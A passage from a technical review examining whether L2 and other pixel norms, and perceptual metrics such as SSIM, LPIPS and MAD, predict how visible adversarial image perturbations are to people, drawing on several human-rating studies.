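| Panda | FGSM | – | – | at least 2,063 |
| Panda | Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 |
| Cat | Central rectangle of 96 pixels | 288 | 35 | 594 |
| Cat | 288 pixels around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 | 628 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 | 1,052 |
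| Cat | Central square | 30,603 | 12 | 2,099 |

On the panda, the just-noticeable norms differ by a factor of nine. Most of these participants would notice an attack that altered 96 scattered pixels with a norm of 800, but most would miss one that altered the whole image with a norm of 4,000.

The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, does even worse. On the panda, the median just-noticeable L1 norm was 8,928 for the 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581 for FGSM, about 120 times as much. The L∞ norm errs in the opposite direction. On the cat, people needed a change of 35 levels to notice the small rectangle but only 12 for the large square.

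### A test of every p-norm at once

Since L1 makes widespread changes look too visible and L∞ makes them look too invisible, some norm in between might get them right. All these norms belong to one family, the p-norms:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the L1 norm and setting it to 2 gives the L2 norm. As p grows, the result approaches the L∞ norm. Testing every value of p separately would be impossible, but Sen and colleagues found a way around this. When s values all change by a grey levels, the formula reduces to

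a · s^(1/p)

If two changes alter the same number of values, the factor s^(1/p) is the same for both, so for any p their norms are equal only if a is also equal.

The researchers altered 288 red values in the cat image, either scattered across it or placed around the eyes. The median just-noticeable change was 62 levels for the scattered pixels and 37 for those around the eyes.

| Norm | Scattered pixels | Pixels around the eyes |
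|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 17,856 | 10,656 |
| p = 2 | 1,052 | 628 |
| p → ∞ | 62 | 37 |

The first number in every row is 1.68 times the second, and the ratio would be the same for any other p. So no p-norm can give the two changes the same size, although participants found them equally noticeable. The difference had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 of arising by chance. Letting p vary between photographs would not help, because both changes were made to the same photograph of a cat.

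In the panda image, too, changing red in 288 scattered pixels alters as many values as changing all three channels in 96, but people noticed the first change at 57.5 levels and the second at 31.

In a further test, people noticed a change to a square of the panda image at 6 levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. If visibility grew with the norm, they would have noticed the whole-image change at fewer levels, because altering more values by the same amount raises every p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

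The L0 norm fails to measure visibility because it only counts the changed values, so it stays the same as the change gets stronger. A change that is invisible at 5 levels and visible at 40 has the same L0 norm in both cases.

A few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that one norm fits every change. But these tests used artificial changes to three photographs, so they do not show how poorly the L2 norm measures the visibility of the perturbations attackers use. The norms also failed to different degrees, with p = 3 fitting the answers best overall.

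### Real attacks under one limit

Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks on vision-language models, all with an L∞ limit of 16. They showed each of ten participants 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but they told participants that exactly half were and asked for the 20 that looked most perturbed. The paper's L2 figures appear to be RMS changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them to grey levels.

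| Attack | RMS change | Share of images chosen as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

The shares that the paper calls detection rates are a ranking. Because each viewer had to choose 20 of the 40 images, the four shares must average 50%, whether the perturbations were all obvious or all invisible. When viewers judged M-Attack-V2 images against clean ones at the same limit, they spotted 42% of the perturbed images.

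The result is still informative as a ranking. The attacks were not equally visible, even though they shared an L∞ limit. The L2 norm explains some of the difference, since participants chose images from the two attacks with larger norms more often. But SSA-CWA had a slightly larger norm than AnyAttack, and participants chose SSA-CWA's images 30 percentage points less often. That gap is well above the spreads of about 4 and 8 points that the paper reports for the two attacks. The two-point gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 amounts to only two choices out of a hundred.

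An earlier experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people still recognised what small perturbed images showed, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As Sen and colleagues describe it, people could put two perturbed versions of an image into different categories even when both were at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original. This is evidence against using the norms to measure whether a perturbation preserves an image's meaning. It is weaker evidence about detection, because people can notice changes to a photograph that are too small to make them categorise it differently.

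### Originals, screens and label-only attacks

Whether viewers can see the original affects what an experiment measures. Laidlaw and colleagues showed the original just before or after the perturbed image, and Sen and colleagues let participants return to it, so both tested whether people can tell two images apart. Someone who checks uploaded photographs usually has only the upload. The tests by Redgrave and Czajka and by Zhao and colleagues are closer to that situation, but their participants knew that some images were perturbed and were looking for them. A person with no reason to be suspicious would probably notice less.

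With the step-by-step method, a change that grows slowly over the whole image may be hard to notice from memory, so side-by-side viewing might have lowered the high threshold for that change. Side-by-side viewing would be less likely to remove the difference between the thresholds for the cat's eyes and the scattered pixels, since both changes grew in the same way.

Online participants also use their own screens, which differ in size, brightness and contrast. Sen and colleagues report that nobody in their study used a phone, but they did not otherwise control the display. An absolute threshold, such as 2.0 grey levels for PGD on the macaw, is therefore hard to apply to other viewers. Comparisons between the ten changes are less affected, because each participant judged all of them on every photograph.

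Most of these experiments used attacks that rely on gradients from the target or from substitute models. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) instead showed people the output of a label-only attack. The attack generates a batch of altered images and keeps the ones that the classifier mislabels. Human judgement then replaces the norm, as a person picks the images closest to the original and the attack generates the next batch around them.

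To check whether people agree on what looks close, they ran three rounds of the attack on each of ten small images of traffic signs and everyday objects. Twenty students and researchers then chose the five closest of up to 20 mislabelled versions of each image. On average, two participants' sets of five differed by 0.73 images, and a participant's set differed from the five versions with the smallest L1 norms by 1.18 images.

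In Salamati and colleagues' experiment, nearly four of the five images that participants chose were also among the five chosen by L1 norm, whereas two random choices of five from 20 would share only 1.25 on average. The L1 norm was thus a reasonable guide to which images from the same search looked closest, although the researchers conclude that a ranking by L1 norm differs from human perception. The experiment did not test the L2 norm or whether people could detect a change at all.

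None of these teams reports showing viewers images from the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJumpAttack, so we have to infer how visible those perturbations are from studies of other attacks. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack's median L2 norm for untargeted attacks was 0.84, about a third of the lowest limit that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, at which viewers noticed almost nothing. Its median for targeted attacks was 10.95, above their highest limit, at which viewers called half of the pairs different. If people notice HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations as easily as the ones Laidlaw and colleagues tested, they would see a difference in many of the targeted images that Chen and colleagues thought could pass for the originals, even after a one-second look.

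## Why can perturbations with the same norm look so different?

All the images at a given L2 distance from a photograph form a sphere around it. The norm gives the sphere's radius, but what a viewer sees also depends on where on the sphere the altered image lies. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a picture of Einstein in six ways with almost the same mean squared error, between 306 and 313 on the 0–255 scale, or an RMS change of about 17.6 grey levels. Brightening the whole picture or stretching its contrast did little harm, but blur, compression and two kinds of noise visibly damaged it.

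### What the norm ignores

The mean squared error ignores the same things as the L2 norm. Wang and Bovik list four assumptions that people make when they use any p-norm to measure how faithful an image looks, and argue that none of them holds even roughly:

- The arrangement of the pixels does not matter. Reordering the pixels of the original and the altered image in the same way leaves the norm unchanged. But when Wang and Bovik sorted a picture's pixels by brightness and reordered its noisy copy to match, the noise looked much stronger.
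- The picture underneath does not matter. They added one error pattern to two photographs. The pattern followed the content of the first photograph, and the damage to the second looked far worse.
- The signs of the changes do not matter. Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel brightens a picture, while adding 20 to some pixels at random and subtracting 20 from the rest covers it in grain. The mean squared error is 400 in both cases.
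- All pixels are equally important.

Because the L2 norm ignores signs, it also doesn't distinguish changes in colour from changes in brightness. Adding 6 levels to the red, green and blue values of a grey patch makes it slightly lighter. Adding 6 to red and blue but subtracting 6 from green gives the patch a purple tint, with the same norm.

### Shifting an image by one pixel

Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 colour image is dark grey (50) and the right half is light grey (200). If the edge between them moves one pixel to the right, a column of 224 pixels drops from 200 to 50 in all three channels. That changes 672 values by 150 each:

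‖x′ − x‖₂ = 150 · √672 ≈ 3,888

Shifting the edge by one pixel gives a norm of 15.2 on the 0–1 scale and an RMS change of 10 grey levels. Randomly adding or subtracting 10 levels at every pixel value gives the same norm. The random change would cover both plain halves of the picture with grain, but hardly anyone would notice that the edge had moved. If the picture had four such edges, a one-pixel shift would have a norm of 30.5.

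The same thing happens with photographs. When Wang and Bovik shifted the Einstein picture slightly to the left or right, the mean squared error was 873 or 871, nearly three times that of the noisy version, but the loss of quality was negligible. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, describes the opposite case, in which a perturbation with a small norm can remove an edge or corner that matters a great deal to a viewer.

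The mismatch between L2 norm and visibility affects which perturbations an attack finds, as well as how they score. An attack that minimises the L2 norm will reject a slightly shifted image that fools the classifier if it can find a noise pattern with a smaller norm, even if the noise is easier to see.

### Contrast sensitivity

Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, points out that the L2 norm also gives every spatial frequency the same weight. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given width. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared pixel changes equals, up to a constant, the sum of the squared strengths of all the frequencies in the perturbation. For example, the changes (3, 3, 3, 3) and (3, −3, 3, −3) to a row of four pixels both have a norm of 6, although the first brightens the row evenly and the second is the finest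 pattern the row can hold.

Human vision is more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the smallest contrast an observer can detect, so a person who can just see stripes with 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits a model of contrast sensitivity to measurements from 18 studies. For still patterns of light and dark, sensitivity is highest at middle frequencies and falls for broader and finer patterns. For patterns that differ only in colour, it is highest for broad patterns and falls as they become finer. A soft green tint over a whole cheek is therefore easier to see than green speckles of the same strength.

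*Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex* (2018) found the light–dark peak at 2 cycles per degree of visual angle in five people, though that was the middle frequency it tested. The equivalent in pixels depends on the screen and the viewing distance. In the experiment in *Visual masking in natural scenes*, 85 pixels covered 1.9 degrees, or about 45 pixels per degree. At that distance, noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has a frequency of about 22 cycles per degree, far above the peak. Blotches that repeat every 22 pixels would be at the peak.

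This matters for attacks that save queries by searching only low frequencies. If an attack draws its noise on a 56 by 56 grid and enlarges it to 224 by 224, the finest pattern repeats every 8 pixels, or about 5.6 times per degree. That is much closer to the eye's peak sensitivity than the frequency of pixel-sized grain, so the enlarged noise may well be easier to see at the same norm. Restricting ARS-OPT to low frequencies more than halved its mean distance on Inception-v4, but probably did not reduce the perturbations' visibility in the same proportion.

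How visible a perturbation is also depends on where it is in the image. Ashraf and colleagues account for how sensitivity falls away from the point where a person is looking, more steeply for fine patterns. People tend to look at eyes, which may be one reason the participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones.

### Masking

Contrast sensitivity describes how well people see patterns on a plain background. Photographs are rarely plain, and what is already in the picture can hide a change. This effect is called masking, and camouflage relies on it too. *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1* (2024) illustrates it with a faint striped target, which is easy to see on plain grey but hard to see on a background whose stripes run the same way.

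Wang and Bovik added noise of uniform strength to a photograph. The noise looked severe on the face and other smooth areas, but was negligible where the photograph had patterns and texture. A perturbation that changes 10,000 pixel values by 5 levels each has the same L2 norm whether those values lie in a clear sky or in grass, but a viewer is much more likely to notice the change in the sky.

Masking is hard to reduce to a simple rule. In *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* (2022), observers looked for targets blended into natural images and were best at finding the ones that most resembled their backgrounds. The reason was phase, which is how the light and dark parts of the target line up with those of the image. Changing the phase alone could make a target easily visible or undetectable.

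Suppose a background of smooth stripes varies by 20 levels above and below its average, and a perturbation adds stripes of the same width that vary by 10. If the two sets line up, the result varies by 30 levels, 50% more than before. If the added stripes are a quarter of a cycle out of step, the result varies by only √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 levels, and the stripes move sideways by about 7% of a cycle. Both perturbations have the same norm, but the second mostly just shifts the stripes slightly.

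### A Boundary Attack image and a GenAttack image

Quan gives an example with two altered versions of a photograph of a squirrel, one made by the Boundary Attack and the other by GenAttack (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which is based on a genetic algorithm. GenAttack keeps a population of altered images, rates them using the classifier's scores, and builds the next generation by mixing the pixels of the better ones and adding random changes. The original version keeps every change within an L∞ limit, but Quan used the genetic algorithm to minimise the L2 norm.

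| | Mean squared error (0–1) | RMS change | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 | Colour distortion on the squirrel's neck |
| Boundary Attack | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 | Cleaner |

Quan calls the first number an L2 distance but defines it as a mean squared error. The Boundary Attack's norm is 1.67 times as large, yet its image looks better. That would fit what vision scientists know about colour, since a patch of the wrong colour is a broad pattern.

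One pair of images could be an exception, so Quan's experiment with 165 people is more informative. Participants saw one image at a time and said whether someone had perturbed it to fool an algorithm. The test used 20 photographs and 800 altered versions of them, made by the Boundary Attack and by GenAttack with three different norms. GenAttack reached much smaller L2 norms than the Boundary Attack, but viewers found the two about equally hard to detect. They could hardly tell the Boundary Attack's images from the originals once the attack had run for more than 50,000 iterations. Each image got only five answers, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the attacks.

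Stopping a targeted attack early leaves a different kind of trace. In Quan's examples, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT left "ghosting" after 20,000 queries, and one background showed something like a strong watermark. These marks are presumably remains of the photograph from which the attack started. A faint outline of another animal is much more organised than random grain of the same norm.

### Perturbations that change what people see

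How a perturbation looks also depends on the network the attacker wants to fool. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used gradients to perturb photographs of animals against several versions of ResNet-50. The versions differed only in whether they had been adversarially trained and, if so, with what L2 limit. People recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

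The largest norm in the main comparison was 30, with 224 by 224 images and pixel values from 0 to 1. That is an RMS change of 19.7 grey levels, which is large for an adversarial perturbation but small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. At this norm, the results depended almost entirely on the network:

| Source of the perturbation, L2 norm of 30 | Effect on people |
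|---|---|
| Standard network | Almost no change in the category they reported |
| Network adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 3 | About 90% of answers no longer gave the original category |
| The same trained network, aiming at a chosen category | 60% of answers gave that category (chance: 11%) |

The effect was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Mixing in part of a photograph from the chosen category, up to the same norm, did not change people's answers. So if a targeted boundary attack leaves a faint trace of its starting photograph, the perturbation may have a norm of 30 without making anyone see the target.

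In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) report a similar difference between networks. They attacked models that predict brain activity. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks changed the image in meaningful ways and transferred to other models, whereas those from standard networks often failed to transfer.

These findings make a larger average norm harder to interpret. In targeted attacks, Latent Geometric Chords needed a mean distance more than twice as large on an adversarially trained vision transformer as on an ordinary one. The extra distance might be more visible noise or the beginnings of the target object, and the average doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who saw only the altered image might even find a half-formed bird less suspicious than grainy noise.

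However, a minimal-norm attack stops as soon as the network's answer changes. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed a perturbation about twice as strong as an adversarially trained network did for their answers to change at the same rate, so most viewers would probably still report the original object at the network's boundary. Gaziv and colleagues also used gradient attacks, whereas a label-only attack that estimates the boundary's direction poorly may add more noise and less that resembles the new object.

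### When the correct label changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack by looking for small changes that make people give an image a new label while the model keeps the old one. For a handwritten 8, their program searched the training images for the most similar digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts. It then applied parts of the difference between the two images to the 8, for example erasing enough of it to leave a 3.

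Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Changing an average of 26 of the 784 pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits. The program succeeded for 21% of digits with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and for 37% with a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, which raised the success rate at 0.4 to 88%.

The team then gave the digits that people had relabelled to several models, including three defences from the comparison by Schott and colleagues. The table shows how often each model agreed with people about the new label:

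| Model | Few pixels changed | L∞ limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ limit of 0.3 | 56% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 limit of 2 | 27% | 19% |

The undefended network did best in both columns. The defended networks had learned to ignore changes of this size, including those that turned one digit into another.

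Even a correct proof of robustness does not help here, because it can guarantee a label that people no longer consider right. One model was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people on 12%.

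Tramèr and colleagues did not run an L2 version of the attack on digits. If 26 pixels flip completely between black and white, the L2 norm is √26, or about 5.1, more than twice the largest median that Schott and colleagues measured (2.3, for ABS). The digits therefore don't show that the L2 ranking of those models depended on changed labels.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 22. Beside each they show random noise of the same norm, which they call imperceptible. That seems optimistic, because at 224 by 224 pixels a norm of 19 is an RMS change of 12.5 grey levels, but the noisy photograph certainly still shows a bird. To label both altered versions of the goldfinch photograph correctly, a classifier has to respond to the pineapple and ignore the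 noise, even though both changes have a norm of 19.

### The case for keeping the L2 norm

Wang and Bovik also explain why engineers like the squared error. It takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel value and has no settings to adjust. It is convex and differentiable, so an optimiser can follow its slope towards the original image. The squared errors of independent distortions add up, which is why rounding adds a predictable amount to the squared error of a large perturbation.

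Much of the mathematics of boundary attacks also relies on L2 geometry. The Boundary Attack uses Pythagoras' theorem to return to its sphere, and CGBA's semicircle depends on right angles. Randomised smoothing can certify an L2 radius because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction. A measure that followed human vision more closely would make many of these arguments harder or impossible.

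No simple formula can fully replace the L2 norm either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance always put images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, constructing it would be as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, a program could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. The proof is about labels rather than visibility, so another measure could still predict visibility better than the L2 norm does.

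The strongest practical argument for using the L2 norm is that a small enough norm guarantees an invisible change, whatever its direction. The Boundary Attack's median norm on an undefended ResNet-50 is 0.12, which allows a single pixel to change by at most 18 levels in each of its three channels. If the attack changes more pixels, each must change by less. In pilot tests by McNeal and Ratan Murty, even perturbations with a norm of 5 stayed below the level at which people detected noise.

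That pilot result does not cover every direction. Changing a single pixel from black to white produces a perturbation with a norm of only 1.73, but many people would see it on a plain black background. A norm of 10, which targeted attacks often exceed, is enough to change 33 pixels this way.

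## Does any other measure predict visibility better?

Engineers who work on compression and displays have developed many alternatives to the L2 norm. Most of these measures compare an altered image with its original and return a single number. An ideal measure would return the same number for any two changes that people find equally visible.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. For one window, the formula is:

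SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) · (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) · (c + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the original and altered windows, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and c is their covariance. The three factors compare luminance, contrast and structure, and identical windows score 1. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the formula stable when the other terms are near zero.

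In a window with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, brightening every pixel by 20 levels lowers only the luminance factor, and SSIM is 0.98 (leaving out the constants). Randomly adding or subtracting 20 levels at each pixel lowers the contrast factor to 0.94 and the structure factor to 0.71, so SSIM falls to 0.67. The mean squared error is 400 in both cases, but SSIM correctly rates the random noise as worse.

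The SSIM formula also partly accounts for masking. With the usual constants, noise of 5 levels lowers SSIM to 0.73 in a nearly plain window with a standard deviation of 2, but only to 0.99 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 30.

### Learned distances

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two images. Each layer of an image classifier has many channels, which respond to different patterns at every position in the image. The version that Laidlaw and colleagues used works as follows:

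1. Run both images through the network and record the output of its layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Compute the L2 distance between the two complete lists.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with values of 3 and 4 at some position. Scaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If the altered image produces 6 and 8, the scaled values are the same and the distance is zero. If it produces 4 and 3, the scaled values swap and the distance at that position is 0.28. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the mix of patterns, but not in their overall strength.

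The original LPIPS also weights the channels to fit a collection of human similarity judgements. It can use any network, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that AlexNet, an early image classifier, worked best of the three that LPIPS's inventors tried. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) describes two other learned measures. PieAPP is trained on people's choices of which of two distorted images is closer to a target, and DISTS scores structure and texture separately. DreamSim, a more recent distance, combines features from several networks.

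### Colour differences and visual thresholds

CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours, corrects for people's unequal sensitivity to different colour changes. It compares images pixel by pixel, so, like the L2 norm, it ignores how the changes are arranged.

Threshold models such as HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP simulate the early stages of human vision and predict which differences an observer could see on a particular screen. ColorVideoVDP builds on castleCSF, a contrast sensitivity model by Ashraf and colleagues. MAD (most apparent distortion) combines a threshold model for faint distortions with a comparison of image statistics for obvious ones.

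### Ratings of adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected ratings of 360 adversarial images. They ran six gradient attacks at five strengths on 12 photographs. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw each result beside its original and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The team then compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen other measures, including these:

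| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 norm | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

In rank order, only MAD predicted visibility better than the L2 norm, and SSIM did worse. The paper concludes that norms are unsuitable and that the other measures are a solid alternative, which is fair for L∞ but not for L2.

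PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) had a higher linear correlation with the ratings than the L2 norm did only because PSNR is logarithmic, and the ratings follow the logarithm of the change more closely than the change itself. PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/RMS change), so an RMS change of 2.55 grey levels gives 40 and one of 25.5 gives 20. All the images were the same size, so PSNR contained exactly the same information as the L2 norm.

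High correlations were also fairly easy to achieve in this test. Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths that produced perturbations ranging from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure that grows with strength will separate those extremes. All six attacks add patterns of small pixel changes, so the test did not include recoloured or shifted images, for which the L2 norm is least suitable.

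### Why two tests of deep features disagree

Laidlaw and colleagues did include such images. They compared the mean LPIPS distance for each attack and limit with how often viewers said the pairs were different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. LPIPS predicted viewers' answers better than the L2 norm did, even when its network had random, untrained weights.

This correlation is between averages, with one point for each of seven attacks at each of three limits. Viewers gave only about five answers per pair, too few to measure the visibility of a single image precisely. LPIPS may therefore be good at comparing attacks but less good at comparing two images from the same attack.

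Sen and colleagues were much more negative about deep features. They took the images that participants had found just noticeably different from the original and measured their distance from it in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3. For the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for the PGD attack, although both changes were only just visible. SSIM also gave significantly different values for just-noticeable changes to the panda.

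The disagreement is partly due to the choice of features. The last hidden layer summarises the image's content in 2,048 numbers, whereas LPIPS also uses earlier layers that preserve fine detail and position. Sen and colleagues had also used Inception-v3 as the target of their gradient attacks. Those attacks change the activations in the network's later layers, so a large distance there was to be expected, even if the perturbation looked faint.

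The two studies also used different tasks and criteria. Sen and colleagues let participants strengthen a change until they saw it, and required a measure to give the same value at that point for every kind of change. Laidlaw and colleagues showed pairs of images with changes of fixed strength, and required only that average distance and average visibility rise together. A measure can meet this requirement without meeting Sen and colleagues' stricter one.

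Sen and colleagues found that, of the measures they tried, the pixel norm with p = 3 varied least across just-noticeable images. They divided each measure's standard deviation by the distance it gives between the original and a completely black image, and this choice affects the ranking. Suppose one measure gives 10 and 20 for two equally visible changes and 1,000 for the black image, while another gives 10 and 11 for the same changes and 20 for the black image. The first scores 0.005 and the second 0.025, so the first ranks higher even though its values differ by a factor of two and the second's by only 10%. The result is therefore weak evidence for preferring the 3-norm to SSIM or deep features, and they did not test LPIPS.

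### Contrast sensitivity and masking

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai et al., 2025) tested 34 measures on simple patterns from vision science. It set each pattern's contrast to various multiples of the human threshold, the lowest contrast people can detect, and correlated those multiples with each measure's output. A correlation near 1 means that the output closely follows how far a pattern is above or below the threshold.

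| Measure | Pattern on a plain background | Pattern on matching stripes | Pattern on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| TOPIQ, a learned quality measure | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MAD | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
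| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

LPIPS reproduces masking well, even without being trained to. But it is no better than PSNR at predicting which faint patterns people can see on a plain background, so it may predict how visible noise is in grass better than in a clear sky. ColorVideoVDP has an advantage in the first column because it is built on castleCSF, which Hammou and colleagues used as their reference for human sensitivity.

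SSIM fails on plain backgrounds because it responds most to the finest patterns, whereas people are most sensitive to middle frequencies. An attack that maximized SSIM might therefore replace fine grain with soft blotches that are easier to see. SSIM also responded little to masking, although its formula suggests it would.

For colour, CIEDE2000 gave too much weight to light–dark differences, while LPIPS and DISTS generally gave too much weight to differences in hue. None of the measures reproduced contrast constancy, the finding that fine and broad patterns of equal contrast look about equally strong once both are easy to see. So a measure that weights frequencies by contrast sensitivity may be accurate only for faint perturbations.

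Newer and larger networks are still weak on plain backgrounds. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, ran similar tests on 45 networks that turn images into features. Some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two families trained on very large image collections, matched human masking at least as well as ColorVideoVDP, but none of the 45 networks followed the human threshold for patterns on a plain background. Cai and colleagues suggest that the networks have little opportunity to learn this threshold because natural images contain plenty of masking but few barely visible patterns on plain surfaces.

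### Attacks on learned measures

Learned measures are neural networks, so small perturbations can change their output too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with an original image and two distorted copies, one of which the measure rates as closer to the original. An imperceptible perturbation to that copy often reverses the ranking, while people's judgment of which copy is closer stays the same.

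*LipSim* (2023) reports an attack on DreamSim using 500 ImageNet photographs. The attack searched for tiny perturbations that would increase the DreamSim distance between each photograph and its altered copy. The mean distance rose from 0 to 0.6, which is large for DreamSim, although each photograph and its copy looked identical. The paper introduces a replacement for DreamSim that is provably robust to such perturbations.

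In both cases, the measure overstated an invisible change. An attacker who wanted to hide a perturbation would need the opposite error, a visible change with a small distance. Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because two of their seven attacks searched for adversarial images within an LPIPS limit. The correlation of 0.94 includes those attacks, so optimising against LPIPS did not make it useless for predicting visibility, at least at the limits they tested.

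### SCOOTER

Researchers can also measure visibility by asking people instead of using a formula. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a protocol for this, with software and statistical tests. The protocol is designed for unrestricted attacks, which may recolour or redraw parts of an image and have no limit on the pixel norm.

Participants first take a colour-blindness test and must pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time and without the originals, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more items are attention checks.

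Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if an equivalence test shows that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2. An ordinary significance test cannot show this. If the measured gap is 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.3 either way, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the true gap could be 0.4. They based the 0.2 margin on how much the average rating of real images varied when they repeatedly resampled participants from their first three experiments.

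The study tested six attacks with 346 people, who gave 34,600 ratings. The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
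| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every gap was at least five times the margin, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. This may be partly because the classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably took larger changes to fool than an ordinary network would have. Participants also knew that some images had been modified.

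Fazlija and colleagues then checked whether 15 automatic measures could predict the average rating of each altered image. The highest rank correlation for any attack was 0.46, for TOPIQ on SemanticAdv. For each of the other five attacks, the highest correlation was between 0.10 and 0.27. The best measure for Natural Color Fool was PSNR, which is only the RMS change on another scale.

These correlations are far lower than those of Fezza and colleagues, partly because these participants judged images without seeing the originals. They may accept a red car that used to be blue, although every measure that compares the two images would show a large change. Each correlation also covers only one attack, without the wide range of strengths that made the earlier test easy.

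Noisy ratings explain some of the weak results but not all. Natural Color Fool's images received fewer than two ratings each on average, too few for a reliable score. AdvPP's images received about ten each, yet no measure did better than 0.10 on them.

MAD came first in one set of human ratings and TOPIQ was the most consistent in the other, but both did badly on Hammou and colleagues' basic patterns. Neither study of adversarial images tested HDR-VDP-3 or ColorVideoVDP, which did well on those patterns.

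A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. To screen attacks more cheaply, Fazlija and colleagues had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o rate the same images for at most about $5 per attack. It flagged about 90% of the images from the three colour attacks but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

### Using another measure in a decision-based attack

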